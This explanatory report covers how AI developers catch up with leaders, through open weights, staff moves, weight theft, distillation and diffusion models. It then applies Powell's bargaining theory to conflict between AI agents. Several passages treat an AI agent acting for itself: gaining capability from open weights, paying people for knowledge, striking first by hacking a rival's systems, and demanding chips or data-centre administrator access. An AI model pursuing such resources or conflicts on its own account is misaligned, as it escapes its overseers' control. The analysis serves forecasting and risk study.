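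Leading AI companies can't easily hide that a capability is possible. In November 2026, Inshe TV relayed an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic had unreleased models far stronger than their public ones. The companies had already shown some of what these models could do. An Anthropic mathematician used one to present a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, and an OpenAI model helped produce proofs for hundreds of other problems. Rivals learn from this that such models are possible, but not how to train them.

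### Open weights as a shared floor

When a developer releases a model's weights, every rival with suitable hardware can have that model's abilities the same day. Suppose a leader scores 160 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and three followers score 150, 140 and 120. If somebody then releases an open-weight model that scores 152, all three followers can use it. The gaps of up to 30 points among them disappear, and the leader's margin over each falls to at most 8 points.

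The followers furthest behind gain the most, so the leader's lead over them shrinks the most. A follower at 155 would gain little, except perhaps a second model to study. The released model also stays the same until somebody improves it. If the frontier advances 15 points a year and nobody releases a better open model, a follower that depends on this one will be 23 points behind after a year.

Running a large model takes a lot of hardware. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes a hypothetical future open model with well over a trillion parameters (weights), too large to run on a small home computer. At one byte per parameter, a trillion parameters fill a terabyte of memory. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes, so holding the model would take at least 13 chips, and serving many users or running many agents would take more.

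Open weights help research as well. Lambert points out that when Meta's Llama was the best open model, researchers in the United States and China experimented on it, and their results influenced later models. Alibaba's Qwen has since taken over that role. But a company that downloads a model's weights learns little about the data and failed experiments behind them, so it doesn't learn how to build the model's successor.

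Open weights are probably the easiest of these routes for an agent acting on its own behalf. The agent doesn't need staff, a training run or anyone's secrets, but it does need control of enough servers and a way to move its work to the new model.

#### Will the releases continue?

Lambert expects the best open models to stay six to nine months behind, which assumes developers keep releasing them. In July 2026, China's president, Xi Jinping, praised openness in a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai but also called for laws and monitoring to prevent misuse. Less than two weeks earlier, according to ChinaTalk, Reuters had reported that Chinese regulators were considering limits on overseas access to the country's most advanced models.

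In ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, two writers interpret the speech differently. Lily Ottinger suggests that Xi may have been reassuring developers, many of whom believe strongly in open source, that the government was on their side. Aqib Zakaria's more cynical reading is that some companies wanted to close their models and Xi was discouraging them. Ottinger thinks a Chinese model with the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos would probably change the policy. In one scenario ChinaTalk describes, the model's developer sells access to the full version and releases only a weakened one.

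These are guesses about future policy, and by July China had not blocked open-weight releases. A restriction would apply only to later models, because nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. The gap among followers would therefore reopen gradually, as those with the most compute built models better than the last good open release.

Leading American AI companies may restrict access too. Inshe TV, again relaying Axios, describes a debate inside OpenAI and Anthropic over whether to stop releasing new frontier models and use them only internally. Both companies already keep their best weights private, so the capabilities available to every developer would not shrink, but the companies behind them could no longer train on the newest models' outputs.

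### Moving staff

An employee who changes jobs can bring knowledge that never appears in a paper, such as which experiments failed and which small details made a training run work. The new employer can learn this within days, though it may need months to use it in a finished model. It still needs the chips and data, and often other specialists.

Leading American companies constantly hire from one another. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, reported in 2025 that OpenAI's engineers were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic's were to leave for OpenAI. *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), from the podcast Core Memory, describes constant recruiting raids on OpenAI's research staff. Knowledge also spreads without anyone changing jobs. According to Lambert, people in Silicon Valley accept that employees discuss their companies' latest technical secrets with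 friends at other companies.

Meta is the most suggestive case. After Llama 4 disappointed in the spring of 2025, the company hired researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, including Trapit Bansal, who had helped create OpenAI's reasoning models. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, about two months behind the leaders on the Epoch index. The new staff probably helped, but Meta was also one of the five largest owners of AI compute, and nobody outside the company can separate the two effects.

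One researcher can take only a limited amount of knowledge to a rival. Core Memory describes OpenAI's research group as 500 people with some 300 projects, or fewer than two people per project if each works on only one. A departing researcher might know most of what matters about one project and little about the rest. Hiring a whole team should transfer much more. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* argues that the enormous salaries for individual stars rest on a myth of the lone genius, when science is a team effort.

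The law affects how quickly staff can take knowledge to a rival. California generally doesn't enforce agreements that stop people from joining a competitor, although it protects trade secrets. In Britain, Google DeepMind has reportedly used such agreements to keep some staff away from rivals for up to a year. Since the leading companies are about two months apart, much of what a researcher knows could be out of date by then.

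Companies are also becoming more careful about outsiders. In October 2026, RBC-Ukraine relayed a Reuters report that OpenAI and Anthropic feared that independent safety evaluators could pass secrets to competitors. Proposed remedies included having employees supervise the evaluators and banning evaluators from working for several rival developers at once. These measures would close a minor channel for leaks, but would not affect ordinary hiring, which is a much larger one.

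Staff who change jobs mainly carry knowledge between American companies. This may help to explain why those companies are so close in capability, but it is much less help to a developer in another country that can't recruit from them. An AI agent acting for itself could get knowledge this way only by paying people who know something useful.

### Stolen weights and stolen methods

Stolen weights would take a follower to the leader's current level at once, including the level of models that the leader hasn't released. They then age. Suppose that a follower is six months behind, keeps up the leader's pace with its own models, and steals the leader's best weights but can't improve them:

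| Months after the theft | Lag of the stolen model | Lag of the follower's own best model | Months gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 months | 6 months | 6 |
| 3 | 3 months | 6 months | 3 |
| 6 | 6 months | 6 months | 0 |

After six months, the follower's own models are as good as the stolen one. The follower could keep more of the gain by training the stolen model further or using it to speed up research, but both take compute.

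A stolen method brings no immediate jump in capability, because the thief first has to train a model with it. But the benefit can last longer, since the thief can use the method in every later model. If a method makes training compute three times as effective, and effective compute grows 15-fold a year, the method is worth about five months of progress. The thief keeps that gain while the method remains useful, but loses its advantage over other followers once they find the method too.

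A thief with few chips gains less from stolen weights. With a sixteenth of the leader's inference compute, it can run only a sixteenth as many copies at the same speed, or give each copy less time to think. In the Lyptus Research tests described earlier, giving GPT-5.3-Codex a fifth of the tokens set it back by the equivalent of about ten months of progress. A thief limited to a fifth of the tokens would still do better than with its own weaker model, but it would be a long way behind the leader despite having identical weights.

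#### What has been stolen?

The clearest criminal case involves technology for building models. In January 2026, an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied more than a thousand confidential files about Google's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with two companies in China. Neither company became a leading developer, which fits the view that documents are of limited use without the staff and hardware to apply them. In a 2025 lawsuit, xAI alleged similar theft by a former engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI.

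Weights have also leaked. Meta gave researchers access to its first Llama model in February 2023, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights online. In 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked an early version of a Mistral model. Neither model was at the frontier, so the leaks show that developers can lose control of weights but give very little evidence of what the theft of a leading model would do.

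#### How well do companies protect weights?

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, defines five levels of security. A company at the lowest level can stop amateurs, and one at the highest can stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. The report finds that defending weights against the most capable attackers will take much more investment over the coming years.

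When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it adopted a stricter security standard with more than 100 controls, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Anthropic meant the standard to stop most attackers, but didn't promise that it would stop the most capable states or sophisticated insiders. In its safety framework, Google DeepMind recommends security levels based on RAND's.

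It isn't clear whether theft is becoming easier or harder, because outsiders can't test these defences and a successful thief has good reason to keep quiet. But the incentive to steal grows as leaders hold back stronger models for longer, because theft becomes one of the few ways for a follower to get them.

### How the routes compare

The first route in this ranking could narrow a gap the most, though another may have narrowed it more so far.

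| Route | What it could do for a follower | Main limit | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | Close the whole gap in capability at once | The model ages, and the thief needs chips to run it | Weak, with no well-documented case at the frontier |
| Open weights | Bring any follower to within months of the frontier | Developers or governments may stop releases | Strong on the size of the remaining lag |
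| Published research | Save months for a developer with a good base model | Leaders publish less than they did | Moderate, and mostly from the case of R1 |
| Stolen methods | Save perhaps a few months, for longer | The thief has to train its own models | Weak, because court cases don't show the benefit |
| Moving staff | Help leading companies stay close together | One person knows only part of the work | Weak on size, though the hiring is well documented |

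Open weights have probably done the most to narrow gaps in capability so far, since anyone can use them and developers have released better ones every few months. The order of published research, moving staff and theft is uncertain, partly because they overlap. A researcher who changes jobs may bring the same method that a paper would have revealed or a thief would have taken.

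## Why followers catch up and whether they can overtake

A follower that learns from a leader can improve faster than the leader, because copying a known result usually takes fewer resources than finding it. But there is less to copy as the gap closes, and nothing once the two are level. Whether the follower can then take the lead depends on its own research and on how much each side is willing to spend.

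### Who has more to gain from the next advance

*The Evolution of Market Structure When There Is a Sequence of Innovations* (Vickers, 1986) considers two companies that compete for a series of inventions, each of which makes the winner's product cheaper to produce. The company willing to spend more wins each one. If the companies compete fiercely for customers, the leader keeps winning and pulls further ahead, which economists call increasing dominance. If competition is mild, the company that is behind wins each time, so the two take turns in the lead.

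Suppose that the leader is one step ahead. If it also gets the next invention, it will be two steps ahead. If the follower gets it, the follower will be one step ahead instead. Each company's stake in the invention is its profit if it gets the invention minus its profit if its rival does.

| Competition | Profits one step apart | Profits two steps apart | Leader's stake | Follower's stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
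| Fierce | 6 and 0 | 9 and 0 | 9 − 0 = 9 | 6 − 0 = 6 |
| Mild | 7 and 4 | 8 and 2 | 8 − 4 = 4 | 7 − 2 = 5 |

Under fierce competition, everyone buys from the better company, so the leader will pay up to 9 to stay ahead, while the follower will pay at most 6 to replace it. Under mild competition, both companies have customers and a second step of lead adds little to the leader's profit, so the follower will pay more. The leader will pay more whenever the two companies' combined profit is higher when they are two steps apart than when they are one step apart. This example covers only one round, but companies in a real race also consider later ones.

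In *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly*, Budd, Harris and Vickers (1993) assumed that the gap between two firms can move in either direction at any time, partly by chance. They found that it tends to move in the direction that raises the firms' combined profit, though other effects, such as the cost of research, can outweigh this one.

*Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (2001), by Aghion, Harris and colleagues, assumes that a follower has to draw level before it can move ahead. Level rivals who compete fiercely have a strong reason to innovate, because a firm that gets one step ahead no longer has to match its rival's prices. A little imitation therefore almost always speeds up progress by bringing more rivals level, but a lot of it slows progress down because inventors earn little if rivals soon copy them.

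A simpler version by Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, in *Competition and Innovation* (2005), never lets the leader get more than one step ahead. Suppose that each of two level rivals makes an advance n times a year on average. When one is ahead, the other draws level m times a year through its own research and h times by copying. The two are then level for this share of the time:

(m + h) / (2n + m + h)

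If n and m are both 0.5 and nobody copies, the rivals are level a third of the time. If copying adds one catch-up a year, they are level 60% of the time. Copying makes close races more common, but in this model a rival can take the lead only by making an advance of its own.

The leading American AI companies often seem to overtake one another with new releases. Between the United States and China, the leader has a large revenue advantage. China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours, so the American companies can invest far more. If this led to increasing dominance, the gap between the two countries would grow steadily. The measurements don't show that, and one likely reason is copying.

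These models also assume that a company can spend as much as the potential gain justifies. But a Chinese developer might have a great deal to gain from overtaking and still be unable to buy the chips it needs. Its progress would then depend less on its incentives than on what it can learn from the leader and do with the chips it has.

### Catching a leader that has stopped

Gan's model, introduced earlier for its catch-up times, separates these two sources of progress. The follower's own research advances at speed a. Diffusion closes a share δ of the capability gap G each month. If the leader halts, the gap therefore changes at the rate

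dG/dt = −(a + δG)

Own research closes the same amount every month, while diffusion closes a fixed share of whatever is left. As G shrinks, the follower slows down. Its speed starts at a + δG₀, where G₀ is the gap when the leader halts, and falls by the factor e^(−δt) after t months. The follower draws level when diffusion has nothing left to add, which is when its speed has fallen to a. Setting (a + δG₀)e^(−δT) equal to a and solving for the catch-up time T gives

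T = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δG₀ / a

The quantity u is the ratio of diffusion to own research when the leader halts.

Suppose that the follower was keeping pace with the leader until then. If it held that speed, it would close the gap in exactly its calendar lag, G₀ / (a + δG₀). Because it slows down instead, the catch-up time is longer:

catch-up time / calendar lag = (1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u

This ratio is close to 1 if the follower relies almost entirely on its own research, and it rises without limit as diffusion becomes more important.

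In Gan's case, the lag is six months and the catch-up time is 12, so the ratio of catch-up time to lag is 2. These figures imply that u is about 3.9 and δ is about 13% a month. Diffusion therefore provides u / (1 + u), or about 80%, of the follower's progress when the leader halts. The table shows what happens next, with the gap in months of the leader's former progress and speeds as multiples of the leader's former speed.

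| Months after the halt | Gap | Follower's speed | Share of speed from diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 1.00 | 80% |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.67 | 70% |
| 6 | 1.9 | 0.45 | 55% |
| 9 | 0.7 | 0.30 | 33% |
| 12 | 0 | 0.20 | 0% |

The follower closes more than two thirds of the gap in the first half of the year and takes the second half to close the rest.

Nobody has measured the 80%. Gan infers it from the lag and the catch-up time, and both come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, which gives the lag as four to eight months. The answer changes a great deal within that range:

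| Calendar lag | Catch-up time | u | Share from diffusion | Speed of own research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 12 months | 15.8 | 94% | 0.06 |
| 6 months | 12 months | 3.9 | 80% | 0.20 |
| 8 months | 12 months | 1.4 | 58% | 0.42 |

A follower whose own research runs at 42% of the leader's speed is a much more serious rival than one at 6%, yet their lags differ by only four months. Estimates of a single Chinese model's lag vary by about that much depending on the test. In Gan's fuller version, computing power grows and better AI speeds up research. Fitting that version to the same lag and catch-up time gives a diffusion share of 81%. This is close to the simple version's answer but no better supported, since the inputs are the same.

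### A leader that keeps moving

If the leader advances at speed v instead of halting, the gap changes at v − a − δG. It stops changing when

G = (v − a) / δ

This is the resting gap. If the gap is wider than this, diffusion brings the follower closer, and if it is narrower, the leader pulls away. With the figures from Gan's six-month case, half of any difference from the resting gap disappears in about five months. The next table gives the resting gap for leaders of different speeds, with the follower's own research held at 0.2.

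| Leader's speed | Resting gap | Calendar lag | Catch-up time if the leader then halts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13.5 | 6.8 months | 17 months |
| 1 | 6.0 | 6.0 months | 12 months |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 4.5 months | 7 months |
| 0.25 | 0.4 | 1.4 months | 1.6 months |

When the leader doubles its speed, the gap more than doubles, but the lag hardly changes. In this model the lag can never settle above 1/δ, about 7.5 months, however fast the leader improves, because a larger gap gives the follower more to learn. That would explain how Chinese developers could stay months behind even as the pace of progress varied greatly. It also means a steady lag is poor evidence that the gap isn't growing.

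The follower overtakes only if the leader's speed, v, is below the speed of the follower's own research, a. If v were 0.1, half of a, the leader would lose its lead after about 16 months. If v is above a, the leader stays ahead forever, though its lead may become tiny.

The model can also help interpret growth rates that seem to imply followers will overtake leaders. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes an estimate by Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, which publicly advocates open models. Mozilla calculated that time horizons double every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones, with open models about 4.4 months behind. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in roughly 11 months.

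But open models are then improving about 1.4 times as fast as closed ones. In Gan's model, a follower nine months behind the leader also improves that much faster if the gap eventually settles at six months. The follower slows down as the gap approaches six months and never draws level. A follower that is catching up improves faster than the leader whether or not it will go on to overtake.

#### How little research keeps the lead

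In the fuller version of the model, the leader normally puts half of its computing power into capabilities research. Gan calculates that it could cut that share to 0.86% and still never fall behind. At equal capability, the follower's own research runs at only 13% of the leader's full speed. The model assumes that speed rises with the square root of research computing power, so the leader can match that 13% with less than 2% of its old research budget. If speed rose in direct proportion instead, the leader would need about 6.5% of its total computing power. If the leader puts only 0.5% of its computing power into capabilities research and a quarter into safety research, it loses the lead after about 20 months.

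A follower that overtakes a stopped leader may not stay ahead either. In one of Gan's examples, the leader halts for 36 months while the follower secretly continues. The follower passes the leader after a year, but then has nobody to learn from, and its own research is slow. The leader restarts at month 36 and, less than four months later, becomes the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. This assumes that the follower doesn't use its two years in front to weaken the leader, which a rival AI agent or country might well try to do.

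Gan's equation also lets knowledge flow only from leader to follower. An overtaken leader could presumably learn from its rival too, which would make the rival's lead even harder to keep.

#### Secrecy and chips

A leader that wants more time can try to reduce the follower's diffusion or its own research. In the simple model, with a lag of six months and a catch-up time of 12, a 10% cut in either adds about 0.6 months. Gan tests larger changes in the fuller version:

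| Change to the follower | Catch-up time |
|---|---|
| None | 12 months |
| Research capacity grows half as fast | 13.3 months |
| Own research is 25% slower | 13.5 months |
| Diffusion rate is halved | 14.9 months |

Slower diffusion represents better secrecy, and the two changes to research represent limits on chips. The table doesn't show which policy is better, because Gan doesn't model what they cost or whether a government could carry them out. Halving diffusion delays the follower in catching up with a halted leader by only about three months. Slower diffusion would matter more if it fell much further, or if it stayed low while the leader kept advancing.

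### How far behind without American help?

In its estimates of December 2026, ChinaTalk puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind American ones and thinks the gap would be 13 to 14 months if they couldn't follow the Americans. The first range rests mainly on Epoch AI's comparison of public releases, which gives an average lag of about seven months. The second starts from the Institute for Progress's 13-month prediction, described earlier.

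The prediction of a 13-month lag is based on a 16-fold American advantage in compute, counting the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. Nobody has observed a lag of 13 months. The institute's estimate that distillation recovers about half of the lag rests partly on DeepSeek's experiments with small models.

ChinaTalk calls all the ways of following a leader "drafting", after the cyclist who rides close behind another to escape the wind. Besides using the routes already described, such as published research and theft, a follower can wait for prices to fall. Suppose two developers are identical except that one waits a few months and buys the same training environments and datasets for a tenth of the price. The one that waits can spend the savings on something else. Because of such advantages, ChinaTalk estimates that following is worth slightly more than the 6.5 months credited to distillation.

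#### What would change the estimate

The value of following is the lag that compute predicts minus the actual lag, so an error in either number changes it. ChinaTalk's writer thinks that release dates understate the American lead by about two months, because American companies test their best models for longer before releasing them, and the headline figures don't account for this. If the true lag is nine months and compute predicts 13, following is worth four months instead of 6.5. Using the lag on private benchmarks, which is eight to ten months, would lower the value to between three and five months.

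The compute prediction could be wrong too. If the compute advantage were eightfold, the same method would predict a lag of about ten months, which would leave little more than three months for following to explain.

Chinese developers might also close part of the gap by using their chips better. ChinaTalk doubts this, but the calculation can't separate a leader's help from a follower's own efficiency gains. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a blog post from June, describes training on a leader's outputs as a good way to start teaching a model to reason, but far from the main source of Chinese progress. If that is right, Chinese engineering makes up for more of the shortfall.

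The estimate also counts American chips as the follower's own resources. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate China's homegrown capabilities from those it owes to the United States. They put smuggled chips in the second group, along with distillation, purchased training environments, espionage and the use of American models for research. According to 80,000 Hours, about two thirds of China's AI computing power will come from American chips by the end of 2027. If Chinese developers lost all those chips, a 16-fold American advantage would become 48-fold, and the same method would predict a lag of 18 months. The predicted lag "without American help" therefore depends on whether chips count as help.

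Even with new defences against distillation, the estimate is not a forecast. ChinaTalk points out that hidden reasoning matters less in programming, because when a customer's software runs an American model, the model's actions, such as editing a file or starting a test, remain visible. A follower can train on those actions, check the resulting code by running it, and use reinforcement learning to improve further.

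#### A lost head start or a lower speed

Gan and ChinaTalk agree more closely about what would happen if the leader stopped than about what would happen if a follower lost the help it gets. By ChinaTalk's figures, a Chinese developer working alone would match today's best American models in 13 to 14 months. If American companies stopped today, the developer would need at most that long to catch up, provided its compute and methods kept improving at the usual pace. In Gan's scenario, catching up takes 12 months.

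The two approaches predict different gaps if the help stops while the leader keeps going. In the compute calculation, help gives the follower a head start. Without it, the follower drops to 13 or 14 months behind and then keeps pace, because its compute grows as fast as the leader's. In Gan's simple model, help provides most of the follower's speed. Without it, the follower moves at a fifth of the leader's pace and falls another 0.8 months behind every month, so it would be about 16 months behind after one year and 25 after two.

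The first year would hardly settle which is right, since 14 and 16 months are within the error of current measurements. A follower that had worked alone for two years would be a much clearer test. The answer could also change over time. If leaders increasingly use their own AI to speed up research, a follower without similar AI could lose speed as well as its head start.

Both approaches suggest that a leader can slow down somewhat without losing its lead. In Gan's model, the leader only has to stay faster than the follower's own research. By the compute calculation, American companies that gave up half their effective compute would lose about three months, because each step in capability takes several times the compute of the last. ChinaTalk concludes that slowing down is more compatible with keeping the American lead than many people think.

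### Can an imitator get in front?

Chinese executives have voiced some of the best-known doubts about imitation. According to AI Under Heaven, Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, told the Chinese outlet Waves in July 2024 that without more originality "China will forever be a follower". Two years later ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, used a similar argument to explain the ban on distillation described earlier.

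ByteDance's decision is weaker evidence than it first appears. Zhang's argument comes from a paraphrase in LatePost, a Chinese outlet. The Information reported that ByteDance wanted to avoid trouble with the White House, which could also be true. According to AI Under Heaven, the company had already banned distillation from closed models in 2023, so the main change in 2026 was that it could no longer learn from other companies' open-weight models.

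ByteDance can follow such a rule more easily than most. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that independent start-ups copy because they lack data, whereas developers inside large technology companies can use records from the rest of the business. Access to data can't be the whole explanation, since Anthropic has accused Alibaba, which has plenty of such data, of the largest copying campaign. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* notes that ByteDance also has other revenue, so it can offer a weaker model while it becomes more self-sufficient.

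Gan's equation can't be used to test the claim that imitation never leads to overtaking, because it assumes that diffusion stops when the gap reaches zero. Under the equation, a follower that does no research of its own and starts six months behind a leader that has stopped advancing would be 1.2 months behind after one year and a quarter of a month behind after two, but would never fully catch up.

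Real imitators have ways around this. A follower that copies programming from one leader and mathematics from another could become better overall than either, even if it trails each in that leader's best subject. After copying, it can also practise by reinforcement learning and discover things its teachers never did. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, disputes that copies are always inferior, citing the hacking ability of Z.ai's GLM-5.1. This is one blogger's example from a single field.

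#### Followers that took the lead

Companies that began by imitating a rival have sometimes overtaken it. OpenAI overtook Google with models built on Google's transformer design. Anthropic released its first reasoning model five months after OpenAI had shown that such models worked, and by November 2026 it had the highest-scoring public model on the Artificial Analysis index. A commenter on the AI Under Heaven article predicts a similar path for China, arguing that its companies followed cheaply in solar cells and robots before they tried to overtake.

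The American examples show that a company that learns from others can still take the lead. But both companies could raise enormous sums and buy the best chips, so the examples don't show that a follower can overtake with a tenth of the leader's compute.

In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho considers three ways a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute could make up for the shortage: inventing better methods, reproducing the leader's methods, and training on the leader's outputs. Only the first can put a follower ahead, but the other two can bring it close enough that one good invention could do so. Each of the three narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader.

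Reproducing a method can be quick. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. But the follower still has to train a new model, which might take three months while the leader keeps improving. Ho thinks a follower that trains on a leader's outputs needs several times less compute, but probably not ten times less.

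He also sees no reason to expect better inventions from developers with fewer chips. Scarcity does encourage them to economise and try riskier ideas, since a failed small training run wastes less than a failed huge one. But companies with more compute can test more ideas and pay more for talent. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living.

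#### What followers have invented

DeepSeek's work, especially the attention mechanism and scoring formula described earlier, is the best evidence that followers do more than copy. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth of the training compute of OpenAI's o1, though it calls the figure for o1 a speculative guess. Graham Webster of Stanford University writes in *What if the US and China both have 'leads' in AI?* that Chinese models owe their quality to real innovation as well as distillation. Even Anthropic, which has an interest in stressing theft, lists talent among the reasons Chinese models are close to American ones.

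Most of these inventions make existing kinds of model cheaper. The advances that set a new direction, such as large language models built on transformers, scaling laws and reasoning models, came from Google and OpenAI. The newsletter AI Under Heaven reports that Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, similarly complains that Chinese breakthroughs have optimised AI models without developing their underlying principles. A source told the newsletter that DeepSeek might be building self-driving cars today if ChatGPT had never appeared.

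Chinese developers might follow American ones more because of their circumstances than their ability. More than half of the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin, according to Hindustan Times' count of papers at a leading conference. But Chinese developers have few chips and compete in a crowded market, so it is safer for them to let a rival find out which expensive ideas work. AI Under Heaven notes that Chinese equivalents tend to follow an American advance after four to six months. A Chinese developer with more chips, or a reason to stop waiting, might try expensive ideas first.

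#### Short leads and lasting ones

Followers have already taken the lead on particular measures. In July 2026, Kimi K3 topped Arena's coding leaderboard within hours of its launch, the first Chinese model to do so, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. It also ranked third on Artificial Analysis's index that month. Associated Press' *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026) reports that it had dropped to ninth by mid-September because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had released newer models.

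A follower can lead for a few weeks by releasing a good model at the right moment in its rivals' cycle. To stay ahead, it must match their pace over several releases, which takes compute for experiments as well as for the final model. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* reports that early in 2026 Chinese developers doubted they would outclass American models before 2030, though GLM-5.2 made some more hopeful. Ho thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, but he is less sure about the longer run, when China may make far more of its own chips. He doesn't rule out an earlier surprise from a breakthrough as large as reasoning models.

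The evidence therefore suggests that a lack of compute, more than a habit of copying, is the main obstacle to a lasting Chinese lead. A follower with as much compute as the leader could copy existing discoveries and compete on equal terms to make new ones. An AI agent that can't retrain its own model has almost no research of its own, so it would probably need a better model from someone else to overtake a stronger rival in general ability.

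## How suddenly relative strength can change

An agent can become much stronger overnight if its developer gives it a better model. If it and a rival have divided a market according to their strength, it then has reason to ask for a larger share. When relative strength changes slowly, the two have time to adjust the division gradually, but a sudden change can give the agent that expects to become relatively weaker a reason to fight before the change happens.

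### When a shift breaks a bargain

Fighting usually destroys some of what rivals are fighting over, so there is nearly always a division both would prefer to a fight. The political scientist Robert Powell explains why they may fight anyway, even if each knows exactly how strong the other is. A side that will be stronger next year can promise generous terms now, but nothing will force it to keep that promise. The other side can foresee this and may do better by fighting while its chances are still good.

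Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, found this problem in models of coups, civil wars and party politics, and derived a general condition for it. If side 1 is gaining strength on side 2, a peaceful bargain is impossible when

δM₁(next period) − M₁(now) > B − (M₁(now) + M₂(now))

M is what each side could secure by fighting, and B is the value of everything they have to divide from now on. The discount factor, δ, is what a unit next period is worth today. The left side of the formula is the growth in side 1's strength over one period, and the right side is what the two sides would save by not fighting, so a bargain fails when the growth is larger than the saving.

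#### Two agents and one unit a period

Suppose two agents divide one unit per period and the discount factor is 0.9, so all present and future units are worth 10 today. Fighting destroys a fifth of everything, which leaves 8 for the winner. One agent has a 50% chance of winning now, so fighting now is worth 4 to it, but its chance of winning will fall to q next period.

If this declining agent waits, the most it can get this period is the whole unit. Suppose that its rival will concede only what the agent could get by fighting next period, which is 8q. The agent then fights now if

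4 > 1 + 0.9 × 8q

That is true when q is below about 42%, so a fall of little more than 8 points is enough to start a fight.

The declining agent can tolerate a much larger fall if it expects to keep everything saved by not fighting. Its rival must still get at least 8(1 − q) next period, because it could get that much by fighting, so up to 2 + 8q is left for the declining agent. The declining agent then fights only if q is below about 17%. Powell's condition holds below that threshold, because no promise that the rival has reason to keep would be generous enough to prevent a fight.

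#### Does it help to renegotiate more often?

If the agents renegotiate more often, their relative strength shifts less between bargains. Whether this prevents a fight depends on what the declining agent expects from later bargains. The table shows the largest fall in strength, starting from 50%, that this agent will accept between one bargain and the next.

| Bargains per period | If it later gets only its fighting value | If it later keeps all that peace saves |
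|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3 points | 33 points |
| 2 | 4.1 points | 29 points |
| 4 | 2.0 points | 27 points |

If the agent later gets only its fighting value, waiting gains it only a bigger share until the next bargain. That gain shrinks as bargains become more frequent, so renegotiating more often still doesn't let the agent accept a fall of much more than 8 points per period.

If the declining agent keeps what peace saves, the saving is worth about 2 units however soon the next bargain comes, while more frequent bargains make each fall in strength smaller. A single fall from 50% to 10% would then start a fight, but four falls of 10 points would not. Keeping half the saving would also work if the falls were small enough. Frequent renegotiation therefore prevents a drift in strength from starting a fight, as long as the weaker side can count on getting somewhat more than it could by fighting.

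#### Surprise attacks and risky concessions

For very patient agents, the critical fall is d / (1 − d), where d is the share that fighting destroys. If fighting destroys a fifth, the critical fall is 25 percentage points. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that the same limit applies in two other situations.

When there is an advantage to striking first, a side that keeps talking gives its rival the chance to attack first, which has the same effect as a sudden loss of strength. If each side would win more than 62.5% of the time by attacking and less than 37.5% if attacked, being attacked first lowers a side's chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points. Hacking may create this kind of advantage, because an agent that gets into a rival's systems first can disable the rival's defences.

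Relative strength can also change suddenly when one side makes a concession that itself strengthens its rival. Powell's examples for states include strategic territory such as the Golan Heights. For AI agents, the concession could be a block of chips or administrator access to a data centre. Handing it over may look like a small loss, but the rival can use it to demand more.

A much smaller fall in relative strength can start a fight when fighting destroys little. If a fight would destroy only 5% of the total, a fall of about 5 points can be enough to start one, but if it would destroy half, no fall is large enough. Many conflicts between software agents, such as price wars or attempts to lock each other out of an account, might destroy very little. The agents' bargains could then be more fragile than those between countries, whose wars kill people and destroy cities.

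#### Does this happen in practice?

Shifts this large are unusual between states. Powell suggests that differences in economic growth are too small to cause war in this way, and *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) calls large and rapid economic shifts exceedingly rare. Powell finds the strongest direct evidence in legislatures, where a party that expects to lose power makes its policies hard to reverse. An election can change the balance of power in a day. Releasing a new model is more like an election than like economic growth, because rivals may know roughly when it will happen and the change takes effect at once.

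Powell's condition also assumes that nobody can enforce promises. Agents that work for companies may be able to sign contracts that courts will enforce, which would make a shift in strength matter less. Greater intelligence alone might not prevent conflict. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* applies the same puzzle to AI systems with general ability at or above human level, and argues that they might not avoid conflicts that are costly by their own standards.

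### How often the lead changes

Leads at the frontier are short. Epoch AI counts 17 models that held the top score on its Capabilities Index (ECI) between February 2024 and June 2026. Their median lead was about seven weeks, and the longest, by OpenAI's o1, was 98 days. GPT-4, which led before them, held the top score for 352 days.

Most of the recent steps were small. Subtracting the scores in Epoch AI's table gives these gains for the models that took the top spot after GPT-5:

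| New leader | Month | Gain over the previous leader |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 0.5 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 3.0 points |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 1.3 points |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | 1.1 points |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 2.1 points |
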